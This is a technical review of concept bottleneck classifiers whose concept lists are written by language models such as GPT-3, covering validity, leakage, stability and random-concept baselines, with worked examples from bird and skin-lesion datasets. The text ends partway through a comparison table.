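# Concepts proposed by language models in concept bottleneck classifiers: validity, stability and expert audit

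## How a concept bottleneck model works, and what a valid and stable vocabulary means

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "the wing is black" or "the X-ray shows a bone spur", and then computes a label from those scores alone. A concept is a property that a person can check in the input, often by answering a yes/no question. The list of concepts is called the model's concept vocabulary. Because the label depends only on the concept scores, a doctor or a birdwatcher can see which scores led to a prediction, correct one that looks wrong, and see whether the label changes.

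All of this depends on having a good list of concepts. In the early work, experts chose the concepts and people labelled the training examples with them by hand. This is expensive because a vocabulary of 100 concepts requires 100 extra labels per example. From 2023 on, with systems such as Label-free CBM and LaBo, researchers increasingly had a language model write the vocabulary and a second model score the examples on each concept. Such lists are cheap to produce and read fluently, but they may not be valid, and running the same procedure again later may produce a different list.

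### The two parts, and how to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name and usual notation in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. In Koh's version, a concept encoder g turns an input x into concept scores, and a label predictor f turns those scores into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The encoder is usually a deep network that people can't interpret, but the label predictor is usually linear, with one readable weight per concept for each label.

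Each training example needs both concept values and a label. Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from the input and f to predict the label from the true concept values, so f receives g's imperfect estimates only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on g's outputs, which lets f adapt to g's systematic errors. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box, and as λ grows, the result approaches sequential training.

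Koh and colleagues tested these models on two tasks. The first used 36,369 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis. The researchers merged the grades into four levels, 0 to 3. Ten concepts, also from radiologists, described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space. With a ResNet-18 image network as encoder, the bottleneck did not increase the error. The sequential and joint models had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for a comparable network with no concepts.

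The second task was CUB, a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs from 200 species, with 112 attributes as concepts and an Inception-v3 network as encoder. Here the bottleneck did reduce accuracy. The black box got the species wrong in 17.5% of photographs, the joint model in 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models in about 24%.

In return, the design lets a person overwrite a concept score and have the model recompute the label. On the knee task, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task the gain was also large, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes (such as all the wing colours at once). The researchers copied the corrections from the dataset's own labels instead of asking a radiologist to make them, so the figures describe a user who always enters the right value.

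In the knee experiment, Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 clinical concepts in the expert vocabulary, among them cysts and calcification, because at least 95% of the training X-rays did not show them and the network could not learn them. In a joint model with a small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse, because the model's scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

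The bird labels also may not match what a photograph shows. Crowdworkers disagreed about the labels, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that a bird photographed from behind may therefore be labelled "striped breast". This matters because CUB is widely used. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found it in 72 of the 123 CBM papers they counted.

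### A skin-lesion model small enough to compute by hand

Take an invented model that estimates the chance that a photographed skin lesion is a melanoma. It has three concepts, and its label predictor adds up

z = −1.5 + 2 × (irregular border) + 1.5 × (several colours) − 1 × (symmetrical),

then converts z to a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the encoder gives a lesion the scores (1, 0, 1), meaning that it has an irregular border, has one colour and is symmetrical. Then z = −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. A clinician looks at the photograph, sees brown, black and a patch of red, and changes the second score to 1, which raises z to 1 and the probability to 0.73. The clinician can do this without knowing anything about neural networks, and could also object to the weights, for instance if the weight for "symmetrical" were positive.

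A machine can take over three separate jobs in building a concept bottleneck model (CBM): proposing the concepts, annotating each training photograph with a value for each concept, and selecting which proposed concepts to keep. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 CBM papers, distinguishes the first two as "semantics" (which concepts, and what they mean) and "grounding" (how a model detects them in data). Selection is often part of one of these jobs, as it was when Koh and colleagues dropped the rare knee findings, but it can also be separate. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that starts from a large machine-made pool and, in each round, adds the concept that best accounts for the classifier's remaining errors.

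It helps to distinguish choosing the concepts from annotating cases with them, because a clinician using the model can quickly correct a wrong annotation but cannot add a concept that is missing from the list.

### How the list can fail

Concepts have content validity if they can be checked in the input, are relevant to the task, and together cover what matters for it. The skin model can fail to meet each of these conditions.

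Suppose a language model proposes the concept "the lesion has grown since last year". A dermatologist would want to know this, but a single photograph can't show it. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which rates how well a phrase fits an image, still returns a score because it does so for any phrase. That score must come from something else in the picture, and the clinician has no way to correct the score. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that popular systems contain non-visual and irrelevant concepts, which still affect the decisions.

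A concept can be easy to see in an image and still be irrelevant to the diagnosis. For example, the list might include "a ruler lies beside the lesion", and training might give it a weight of +1 because doctors had measured the lesions that worried them. Anyone can check for a ruler, and the encoder may never get it wrong. A ruler in the image then raises the model's output for the lesion with scores (1, 0, 1) from 0.38 to 0.62. Checking the scores won't catch this problem, so someone who knows dermatology has to read the list together with its weights.

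The invented model also has no concept for streaks, one of the signs clinicians look for in melanoma. A lesion with a regular border, one colour, good symmetry and obvious streaks gets z = −2.5, a melanoma probability of 0.08. All three concept scores are correct, so the clinician has no wrong score to overwrite.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured this effect with pictures of made-up robots, which they sorted into two kinds by a rule they had set. Their training sample showed only six of ten foot shapes, so a vocabulary written from that sample left out the other four. With every listed concept corrected, a standard CBM correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. With the full vocabulary, it correctly classified 93% and 91%. Three architectures that pass extra image information to the label predictor did not make up for the missing concepts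 either, since none of them outperformed the black box.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give a formal version of completeness in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They call a vocabulary sufficient when the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide, and they score it from 0 to 1 by the share of the available information about the label that the concepts capture. This measure is useful but narrower than what a clinician means by completeness. Adding the ruler to the skin model would raise the score, because the ruler predicts the label in that dataset.

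### How the scores can fail

Even a good list of concepts can be annotated inaccurately. Annotation accuracy is how closely the values a machine gives a concept agree with those an expert gives it. The missed colours in the worked example are an error made when the model is used, and intervention fixes it. An error in the training annotations does more lasting harm. If the annotating model had marked "several colours" wherever the flash left a glare, the label predictor would have learned that the concept is a poor predictor of melanoma, and the concept's weight might have ended near zero. The clinician's correction would then have almost no effect on the prediction.

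Average accuracy also doesn't show which concepts the errors fall on. In the robot experiments, a language model and a simulated expert answered the concept questions about equally well overall, but the expert's corrections fixed far more predictions. Most of the language model's mistakes were on one concept, whether the robot had knees, which was also the concept that most often needed correcting.

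Leakage, which is harder to see, occurs when a concept score carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name describes. Havasi and colleagues explain it with a classifier of cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so accurate scores cannot separate them. But scores are usually fractions, and the encoder can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. The label predictor uses this difference to classify correctly, but a reader could not guess why from the concept names.

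Consider a hypothetical case in the skin model with two lesions, one harmless and one a melanoma. Any dermatologist would call both symmetrical, and both have an irregular border and a single colour. The encoder gives the harmless lesion a symmetry score of 1 and the melanoma a score of 0.6, which both round to "yes". The model's melanoma probabilities are 0.38 and 0.48, so a clinic that refers every lesion above 0.4 catches the melanoma. If a clinician confirms that the melanoma is symmetrical by setting its score to 1, its probability drops to 0.38 and the clinic doesn't refer the patient. The correction is accurate, but it removes the extra information about the diagnosis that the score of 0.6 carried.

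This effect has also been found in an experiment. When Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP to annotate the robot concepts, replacing all of a label-free CBM's uncertain scores with the correct values reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To see why, they replaced the scores with the model's own predictions rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though this corrected no errors.

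Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Under this definition, a concept leaks about the task when its score shares more information with the label than the true concept value does. A score can also leak about a different concept, by the same test. Researchers disagree about how to prevent leakage. Havasi and colleagues pass only 0 or 1 to the label predictor, which they say stops it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had warned that leakage may persist whatever form the scores take.

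Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether leakage should always be removed. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model without any leakage loses accuracy, and some leakage is benign if training also makes the model respond properly to corrections. On this view, a reader also cannot fully reconstruct the reasoning of a leak-free model whose list has gaps. This seems right about accuracy, but it does not help someone judge the vocabulary, because a leaky model's high accuracy may depend very little on the listed concepts.

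### Stability

Stability is the degree to which the same concepts return after a change that should not matter, whether in the random seed, the wording of the prompt, the language model or the sample of data. A common measure is semantic Jaccard similarity, which counts near-synonyms as matches and divides the number of matched concepts by the number of distinct concepts in two lists. If one run gives "irregular border, several colours, symmetrical" and the next gives "ragged edge, several colours, streaks", two of the four distinct concepts match, so the similarity is 0.5. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar average, 0.48, across five lists from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct for the same image dataset.

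Jaccard similarity needs a rule for what counts as a near-synonym, and a looser rule gives a higher figure. *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (2026) avoids this rule by matching the concepts from two runs so that the pairs are as similar as possible, then averaging the similarity of the pairs. Partial similarity counts toward that average, so the results are not comparable with Jaccard figures.

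A stable list of concepts can still be invalid. A language model with its randomness switched off may propose "has grown since last year" on every run, even though a single image can't show growth. If the list changes between runs, both versions may still be valid, because dermatologists can reach a diagnosis from more than one set of signs.

Accuracy gives little warning of these problems. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), a study of video classification, asked GPT-5 for five distinct lists of concepts, and the classifier's accuracy changed only moderately from one to the next. To a developer this looks like robustness, but it also means that an auditor cannot rely on accuracy to show that the vocabulary has changed.

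An audit applies only to the list of concepts that was reviewed. Suppose a panel of dermatologists approves the three concepts and their weights, and the next run replaces "several colours" with "streaks". The panel has to judge the new concept and also re-examine the ones that stayed. If irregular borders and mixed colours tend to occur together, the weight on "irregular border" will probably grow to compensate for the missing colour concept. A hospital can avoid this by freezing the approved list and model. The problem returns when the vendor retires the language model, when the classifier needs retraining on new data, or when a second hospital runs the same procedure and relies on the first one's audit.

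## Label-free CBM and LaBo: concept lists written by GPT-3

A dermatologist could read the invented skin model's three concepts in a few seconds. The lists GPT-3 wrote for CUB's 200 bird species are much longer, with 211 concepts in Label-free CBM and 10,000 in LaBo. Both systems remove bad concepts with automatic rules instead of an expert's judgement.

### From a species name to a list of features

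Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, aimed to turn any image network into a CBM without concept labels. They prompted text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, for three lists per class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Each prompt included two worked examples, such as a goldfish with "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". They ran every prompt twice and combined the answers.

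For CUB, the researchers used only the first request. Asking for superclasses would have added little, since every class is a bird. The request for surroundings is risky because it asks for context. In a skin-lesion dataset, a truthful answer could include the ruler photographed beside the lesion.

GPT-3's answers for all 200 species went into one shared list, so a concept it wrote for one species can count for or against another. When the model correctly labelled one photograph as a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most to the decision. The absence of "a rosy breast", presumably a feature of some other species, also raised the model's confidence.

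### Five filters

GPT-3's raw answers pass through five filters before they become the final concept list. Oikarinen and colleagues published every concept deleted in one run on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. That run began with 177 concepts and ended with 142.

| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Deleted from the CIFAR-10 list |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3, including "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
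| Class names | its similarity to any class name is above 0.85 | 10, including "a cat", "vehicle" and "truck driver" |
| Near-duplicates | its similarity to a concept already listed is above 0.9 | 10, including "4 wheels" and "the ocean" |
| Presence in the data | its five highest CLIP scores average below a cut-off (0.25 here, 0.26 for CUB) | 7, including "legs", "a mechanic" and "passengers" |
| Learnability | the network reproduces CLIP's scores for it with a similarity below 0.45 | 5, including "a bed" and "a wheel" |

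The length limit keeps explanations readable, but it removes concepts regardless of whether they are true or visible. One of the three phrases it deleted accurately described a woodpecker's feet, which have two toes pointing forward and two backward.

The next two filters compare the meanings of phrases. Two text encoders turn each phrase into a vector, and the filters measure how closely the vectors' directions match. The first filter deletes concepts that nearly copy a class name, which prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". It cannot catch irrelevant concepts, because a phrase that has little to do with birds is also unlikely to resemble a bird's name. The second filter removes near-duplicates such as "4 wheels" beside "four wheels", but because the list already had "large eyes", it also deleted "large, bulging eyes", which would help to tell a frog from a deer.

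Only the fourth filter tests whether a concept appears in the photographs, and it uses CLIP's scores, with mixed results. It deleted "legs" and "long legs" from a dataset with many images of horses, deer and dogs. It can also keep an invisible property if CLIP gives that phrase high scores for some other reason.

The learnability filter comes after the concept encoder has been trained. For each concept, let P be CLIP's scores across all the photographs and q the scores from the new encoder. The method rescales both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every value, and computes

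similarity = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖).

Cubing gives the most weight to photographs with extreme scores, because a value of 3 becomes 27 while a value of 1 stays at 1. A concept fails if the similarity on held-out photographs is below 0.45. This test identifies concepts that the encoder could not learn, but it only compares the encoder's scores with CLIP's. If CLIP gave high scores for "loud, rasping voice" to birds with open beaks, the concept would pass with an encoder that detected open beaks.

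Filtering cannot add a concept that GPT-3 left out. Oikarinen and colleagues found such a gap in their ImageNet model, which misclassified a barn spider as a European garden spider because its list had no concept that distinguished the two. They suggest pairing automatic generation with a human expert, and they still prefer methods that use concept labels for medical datasets that have them.

They set the thresholds largely by trial and error, and accuracy was little help in choosing them. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 86.3% with all the filters and 86.6% with none. The filters did make the model easier to interpret. Without them, its three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", and "bed" had a small positive weight. On CUB, the filtered model identified 74.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck.

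### LaBo: fifty phrases for every species

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, collected far more text and then selected from it. Their system, LaBo, also used text-davinci-002. They used five prompts, covering what a class looks like and its appearance, colour, pattern and shape, to generate 500 sentences per class, at a cost of about 20 cents.

The prompts for CUB included the word "bird" after the species name. This reduces a common error in which GPT-3 describes the wrong meaning of a class name. For example, GPT-3 described a bishop when asked about "bishop of llandaff" without being told that it was a flower. Adding the category does not always work, since GPT-3 still described the computer device when the class was the animal "mouse".

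A smaller language model, T5, then cut the sentences into phrases. The researchers had trained it on 500 sentences that they had split by hand. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" should become "brown" and "white chest". Simple rules then replaced any class name with a general word such as "bird". They deleted a phrase if it contained all the words of a class name in another order, as "a cake made of carrot" does for "carrot cake".

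LaBo keeps 50 phrases per class. It looks for the set C that maximises

F(C) = α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max φ(s, c),

where α and β set the balance between the two parts. D(c) measures discriminability, meaning how unevenly CLIP associates phrase c with the classes. If p is each class's share of that association, D(c) is the sum of p log p. Suppose there were only two species. A phrase like "brown wings" that fitted both equally would score −0.69, while "red head", with 90% of its association on the woodpecker, would score −0.33 and rank higher.

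The second part rewards diversity. For each candidate phrase s, it takes the similarity, written φ, between s and the most similar phrase already chosen, then sums these values. Once "red head" is in the set, "bright red head" adds almost nothing to the sum, but "white belly" adds more. Yang and colleagues call this coverage, but it is measured only against the phrases GPT-3 wrote. If none of the 500 sentences mentioned a field mark that birdwatchers rely on, its absence would not affect the score.

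LaBo uses CLIP's similarity between a photograph and a phrase as the concept score instead of training a concept encoder. It learns only the label predictor, whose weights are initialized to favour the species each phrase was written for. It also has no cut-off for removing phrases about things a photograph can't show. For the arctic tern, one of the three phrases with the largest weights was "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". For the horned lark, two of the top three phrases conflicted, with one describing a white horn on each side of the head and the other a black one.

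### What people made of the phrases

Yang and colleagues paid crowdworkers to check the five highest-weighted phrases for each of 20 classes in every dataset. To measure a phrase's factuality, the crowdworkers looked at ten photographs of the class, and the score is the share they judged the phrase to describe. Groundability is the same share for the ten photographs that CLIP ranks highest for the phrase, so it tests whether CLIP's scores follow the phrase's meaning.

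On CUB, factuality was 28% and groundability 16%, compared with averages of 24% and 14% over all 11 datasets. Factuality may understate how many phrases are true, since a correct description of a bill fails on any photograph where the bill is hidden. Hidden parts don't explain the low groundability, because it was measured on the photographs that CLIP had picked as the best matches. Yang and colleagues call the phrases "largely coherent, factual, and groundable", which fits these figures poorly, although their phrases did beat ones taken from WordNet and Wikipedia on ImageNet.

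The selection formula was meant to find informative concepts, but it also made the scores less faithful to the concepts' names. When the researchers chose phrases at random from the same candidates, factuality on CUB fell to 23% but groundability rose to 23%. Their explanation is that the formula favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match.

Crowdworkers also marked faulty phrases. On average, they marked 4.8% as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know. An expert might well know some of those words, and the crowdworkers may have accepted statements that an ornithologist would reject.

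Oikarinen and colleagues obtained better ratings with a more lenient question. They showed crowdworkers the ten highest-scoring photographs for each of their 4,505 ImageNet concepts and asked whether the concept's name matched the set as a whole. About 76% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", compared with 65% for machine-written descriptions of the units in an ordinary network. Four of the researchers repeated part of the rating without knowing which system they were judging, and rated both systems lower than the crowdworkers had.

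### The skin-lesion list

LaBo's tests included HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. Yang and colleagues printed the three highest-weighted phrases for four of the classes.

| Class | What the three phrases describe |
|---|---|
| Melanoma | a flesh, brown or black colour; a dark brown or black colour; large size and darkness |
| Melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles) | a small, round, slightly raised shape; a tan colour; a dark brown or black colour |
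| Benign lesions | a rough or scaly surface; any colour from light brown to black; a darker colour, such as brown or black |
| Dermatofibroma (a harmless skin nodule) | a thin white halo; a red, brown or purple colour; a general lack of pain |

A photograph cannot show whether a lesion hurts. The colour phrases are visible and probably true, but they barely separate the classes, because dark brown or black counts towards melanoma, moles and benign lesions. "Flesh-colored, brown, or black" describes so many lesions that a clinician would rarely have reason to correct it. None of the three melanoma phrases mentions an irregular border, asymmetry or several colours within one lesion, though some of the other 47 may.

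Raters put the phrases' factuality at 15% and groundability at 19%, but the model still classified 81.4% of the test photographs correctly, against 83.2% for a classifier working directly on CLIP's image features. The raters were not dermatologists, so their ratings cannot establish whether the phrases are medically sound. The ratings do suggest that CLIP's scores for a phrase often depend on something other than what the phrase describes.

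### How a mineral's hardness got into a list about birds

Debole and colleagues searched the published CUB vocabularies for invalid concepts. In the Label-free list they found "a Mohs hardness of 10", the hardness of diamond, and several sounds, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a loud, harsh cry". The list for VLG-CBM, a 2024 successor to Label-free CBM, included "a trackpad or mouse".

Nobody has reported which species led GPT-3 to write about hardness. The Label-free prompt gives the class name without saying that it belongs to a bird, so GPT-3 may have mistaken a species name for something else, as it did with the bishop. The phrase then easily passed the length and similarity filters, since it has 21 characters, resembles no bird's name and duplicates no other concept.

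The phrase may never have gone through the two image-based filters. Debole and colleagues count 370 Label-free concepts for CUB, while the final model of Oikarinen and colleagues had 211, so the longer list may date from before those filters ran. If the phrase did pass them, CLIP gave at least a few bird photographs high enough scores for diamond-like hardness, and the encoder learned to reproduce the pattern of scores.

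"Loud, rasping voice" is a different kind of failure because it is relevant to identifying a bird but can't be seen in a photograph. Birdwatchers identify species by their calls, and GPT-3's prompt was about recognising a bird, with no mention of photographs. The text filters don't test for sound. CLIP might score such a phrase consistently if the web captions in its training data mentioned the calls of particular species beside their pictures. The score would then help to identify the bird, but the concept's name would mislead the reader.

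A trackpad is easy to see, but it doesn't belong in a list of bird concepts. VLG-CBM annotates images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around each concept it finds. Either the published list was made before the detector was used to check the concepts, or the detector found a trackpad in some bird photograph. The second is possible if the confidence cut-off is low. Debole and colleagues used 0.15 in their runs of the system.

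LaBo's list contains "song is a trill" and "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses". LaBo has no length limit to exclude the second, and its formula favours any phrase that CLIP associates with only a few species, whatever the reason. A reader would immediately remove the Grandma Moses phrase, but the horned lark's white horns are harder to catch because only someone who knows the bird would object.

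### Removing duplicates and filling gaps

Researchers still use the Label-free recipe with newer language models. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) sends two of the three original prompts to GPT-4 and keeps most of the filters. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses all three prompts with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. On CIFAR-100, its text filters reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26 to 17.

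*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a version of this method to chest X-rays, using GPT-4o to write the concepts and a CLIP model trained on medical images to score them. It allows concepts of up to 50 characters and keeps a concept if at least one training image scores 0.2 or higher. A single unusual X-ray can therefore keep a concept in the list, whereas Label-free CBM averages the five highest scores.

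None of this adds missing concepts to a list. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single pass with a loop. GPT-4o proposes features that distinguish each class from similar ones, and the program trains a classifier on a small sample of images. It then records which classes each concept supports. A concept is redundant if it supports no class, or if a stronger concept supports the same classes to nearly the same degree. A class needs more concepts if none support it, or if exactly the same concepts support another class. GPT-4o writes new concepts for those classes, and the loop ends when every class has its own combination of concepts.

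On CIFAR-10, the loop stopped after four rounds with nine concepts for ten classes. With roughly one concept per class, the method was on average 6.2 percentage points more accurate across five datasets than a LaBo model of the same size. It was also 1.4 points more accurate than Label-free CBM while using far fewer concepts.

Part of that gain comes from giving CLIP the class name together with the concept, so a photograph gets one score for "pointed ears" as a cat and another as a dog. This reintroduces the class name, which Label-free CBM and LaBo were both designed to keep out of the concept score.

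Jiang and colleagues also report an interpretability score of 77%, about 30 points above an earlier compact method. The score comes from GPT-4-turbo's answers to multiple-choice questions about whether the concepts were true of a class and identified it. Much of the score depends on a step in which GPT-4o rejects concepts that do not belong to a class. Without this step, the score on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 40%, while accuracy rose by two points. The score needs a human check because one OpenAI model was in effect evaluating another's output.

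Their test for gaps is also narrower than a clinician's would be. A two-class melanoma classifier could pass it with only two concepts, "dark" and "pale", if each supported a different class.

*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents PS-CBM, which deals mainly with duplicate concepts. LaBo picks phrases separately for each class, so its concept list contains repeats, while Label-free CBM lets every class draw on every concept, including irrelevant ones. PS-CBM shares a concept only among the classes that the concept fits. On CIFAR-10, for example, deer and horses share "hooves", while only airplanes have "horizontal stabilizers".

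GPT-4o builds the list from each class's name and a few photographs of the class, which should discourage non-visual concepts such as birdsong. The program then compares the CLIP scores of every pair of concepts across the training images. If the two sets of scores have a similarity of at least 0.9996, it keeps one concept and assigns it to the classes of both. It also limits how many concepts can belong to only one class.

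PS-CBM used an average of 545 concepts over 11 datasets, against 718 for Label-free CBM and 7,900 for LaBo. With the same image network, it classified 70.1% of the CUB birds correctly, against 58.6% for Label-free CBM and 66.8% for LaBo. On HAM10000 it reached 83.4%, against 70.2% and 77.1%. Zhao and colleagues reported an average accuracy lead over LaBo of 5.5 points, but their results for the individual datasets give an average lead of 3.4 points.

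They also propose a measure that penalises long lists, concept-efficient accuracy:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25,

where m is the number of concepts and k is the smallest number of yes/no answers that could separate the classes. For 200 species k is 8, so LaBo's 10,000 concepts divide its 66.8% by 1.45, giving 46.1. PS-CBM scores 53.3. The measure counts concepts without regard to what they mean, so replacing "a red head" with "a Mohs hardness of 10" would leave it unchanged if accuracy held.

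Merging by CLIP score, unlike merging by meaning, risks combining concepts that describe different features. If CLIP gave "irregular border" and "several colours" nearly the same scores on every lesion, PS-CBM would treat them as duplicates and keep only one name, say "irregular border". A dermatologist reading the list would then not know that it had once included a concept for colour.

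## Random concepts: why high accuracy does not show that a vocabulary is valid

LaBo classified most skin lesions correctly using phrases that crowdworkers could rarely match to the photographs, which suggests that accuracy does not depend on the phrases being true and visible. Several research groups have tested this by replacing sensible concepts with meaningless ones, and found that accuracy hardly falls when the list of concepts is long enough.

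### Absent digits and random words

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* describes an early version of the test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the images, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A classifier given the true answers could only guess, and would be right 50% of the time. The researchers trained one network to score the two concepts, then a second network to predict odd or even from those scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

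The concept network finished training before the odd/even labels were introduced, so its training did not reward it for encoding them. But its two scores were fractions that varied along the main direction in which the images differ, and an image's position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The same researchers then generated concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of pixel values. Each concept was defined by which side of a boundary an image fell on. On images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, a hundred of these concepts gave 92.4% accuracy with fractional scores and 78.3% with true yes/no values. A network working directly from the pixels reached 99%. The random concepts still carried some information about the digits, because all the pixel weights were positive. Each concept therefore roughly measured how much ink an image contained, and a 0 or a 6 usually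 takes more ink than a 1 or a 7.

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a system much closer to LaBo. Like LaBo, it used phrases from GPT-3 and scores from CLIP, in this case the ViT-B/32 version. For comparison, they made nonsense phrases by drawing one to five words at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the classifier correctly identified 67.6% of the CUB birds using GPT-3's phrases and 64.8% using the nonsense phrases. The gap was below one percentage point on six of the eight datasets, and on food photographs the nonsense phrases did slightly better.

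The random phrases also did better than a list designed by people. When CLIP scored the photographs on CUB's own 312 attributes, accuracy was only 52.6%. Judged by accuracy alone, random phrases would be a better vocabulary for birds than descriptions of their bills and wings. The random phrases did better partly because there were more of them, and partly because they were less alike. Yan and colleagues found that, in long lists, phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did worse than random words because CLIP's scores for them overlap so much.

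In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested random text in a classifier that has no bottleneck and is not trained on the task. CLIP compares a photograph with several sentences per class, each containing a description from GPT-3, such as "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape", and picks the class with the highest average similarity. The researchers replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or strings of characters. With CLIP ViT-B/32, average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.3% with the class name alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text. With two other CLIP models, GPT-3's descriptions were more accurate than random text by less than a percentage point.

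Most of the accuracy here comes from the class name, so the result does not show that a classifier can work with nonsense alone. Roth and colleagues attribute much of the gain to averaging, since several wordings of a sentence give a steadier estimate than one. The method of Jiang and colleagues also gives CLIP the class name with each concept, so its accuracy may depend less on the content of its few concepts than it appears to.

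### Why a long list can ignore its concepts' names

The bottleneck results follow from linear algebra. Suppose an image network describes each image with d numbers, called features and written φ. An ordinary linear classifier multiplies φ by a weight matrix W to get one score per class, Wφ. A CBM first multiplies φ by a matrix W_C, with one row per concept, to get the concept scores. It then multiplies those by the label predictor's weights W_F, so its class scores are W_F W_C φ.

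If d of the rows in W_C are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then the concept scores determine the features exactly. In matrix terms, there is a matrix W_C⁺ for which W_C⁺ W_C leaves every set of features unchanged. Setting W_F = W W_C⁺ gives

W_F W_C = W W_C⁺ W_C = W.

The label predictor has undone the concept layer, and the CBM is now the original black-box classifier.

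Take a network with two features, a and b, and an original classifier that computes 2a − b, so W = (2, −1). The concept layer has three rows: (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1). The concept scores are then a + b, a − b and b. With W_F = (0.5, 1.5, 0), the label predictor computes

0.5(a + b) + 1.5(a − b) + 0 × b = 2a − b,

which is the original classifier. For an image with a = 3 and b = 1, the concept scores are 4, 2 and 1, and both versions give 5.

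The calculation does not use the names of the three concepts, which could be "irregular border", "several colours" and "symmetrical", or three random words. Rows of random numbers also work, because d random rows are almost certain to be linearly independent.

The weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) also give 2a − b, so the example has more than one solution. An auditor would conclude from the first set of weights that the third concept has no effect, and from the second that it matters most, yet the two classifiers make the same prediction for every image. When the list has more concepts than there are features, a weight may therefore depend more on which solution training reached than on the concept.

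CLIP ViT-B/32 has 512 features, so Yan and colleagues' 512 random phrases were about as many as the argument requires, and LaBo's 10,000 are far more. But Yan and colleagues also found that 256 random phrases did nearly as well. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains that fewer phrases can be enough because real images do not produce every possible combination of features. If a and b were always equal in the example, the single concept a + b would be enough, with a weight of 0.5. If the features vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts can recover them exactly. If the features lie on a curved surface with m dimensions, the number of random concepts needed to preserve the distances between images grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of d.

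Label-free CBM uses 211 bird concepts, fewer than the 512 features of its underlying network, so the exact argument does not apply to it, though the approximate one may.

The derivation shows what a label predictor can do, but training may not find that solution. The derivation also requires unrounded scores. Rounding them to yes or no loses information, which is consistent with accuracy levelling off at 78% for the random MNIST concepts when they had only yes/no values.

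### Counting the concepts each class uses

The label predictor can rebuild the features only if it can combine many concept scores. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) therefore proposed comparing accuracies only after limiting that number. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. Researchers set the NEC to a small number, often five, by forcing the other weights to zero, and then measure accuracy.

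In the two-feature example, the solution (0.5, 1.5, 0) uses two effective concepts and (1.5, 0.5, −2) uses three. If the limit is one effective concept, no solution exists, because none of the three rows is a multiple of (2, −1). Similarly, five random scores can't reproduce the hundreds of features in a network, so a model that stays accurate with a limit of five must have concepts that are individually informative about the classes.

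*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, which introduces a system called MM-CBM, compares five systems at an NEC of five, all using CLIP's ResNet-50 image network.

| System | CUB | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
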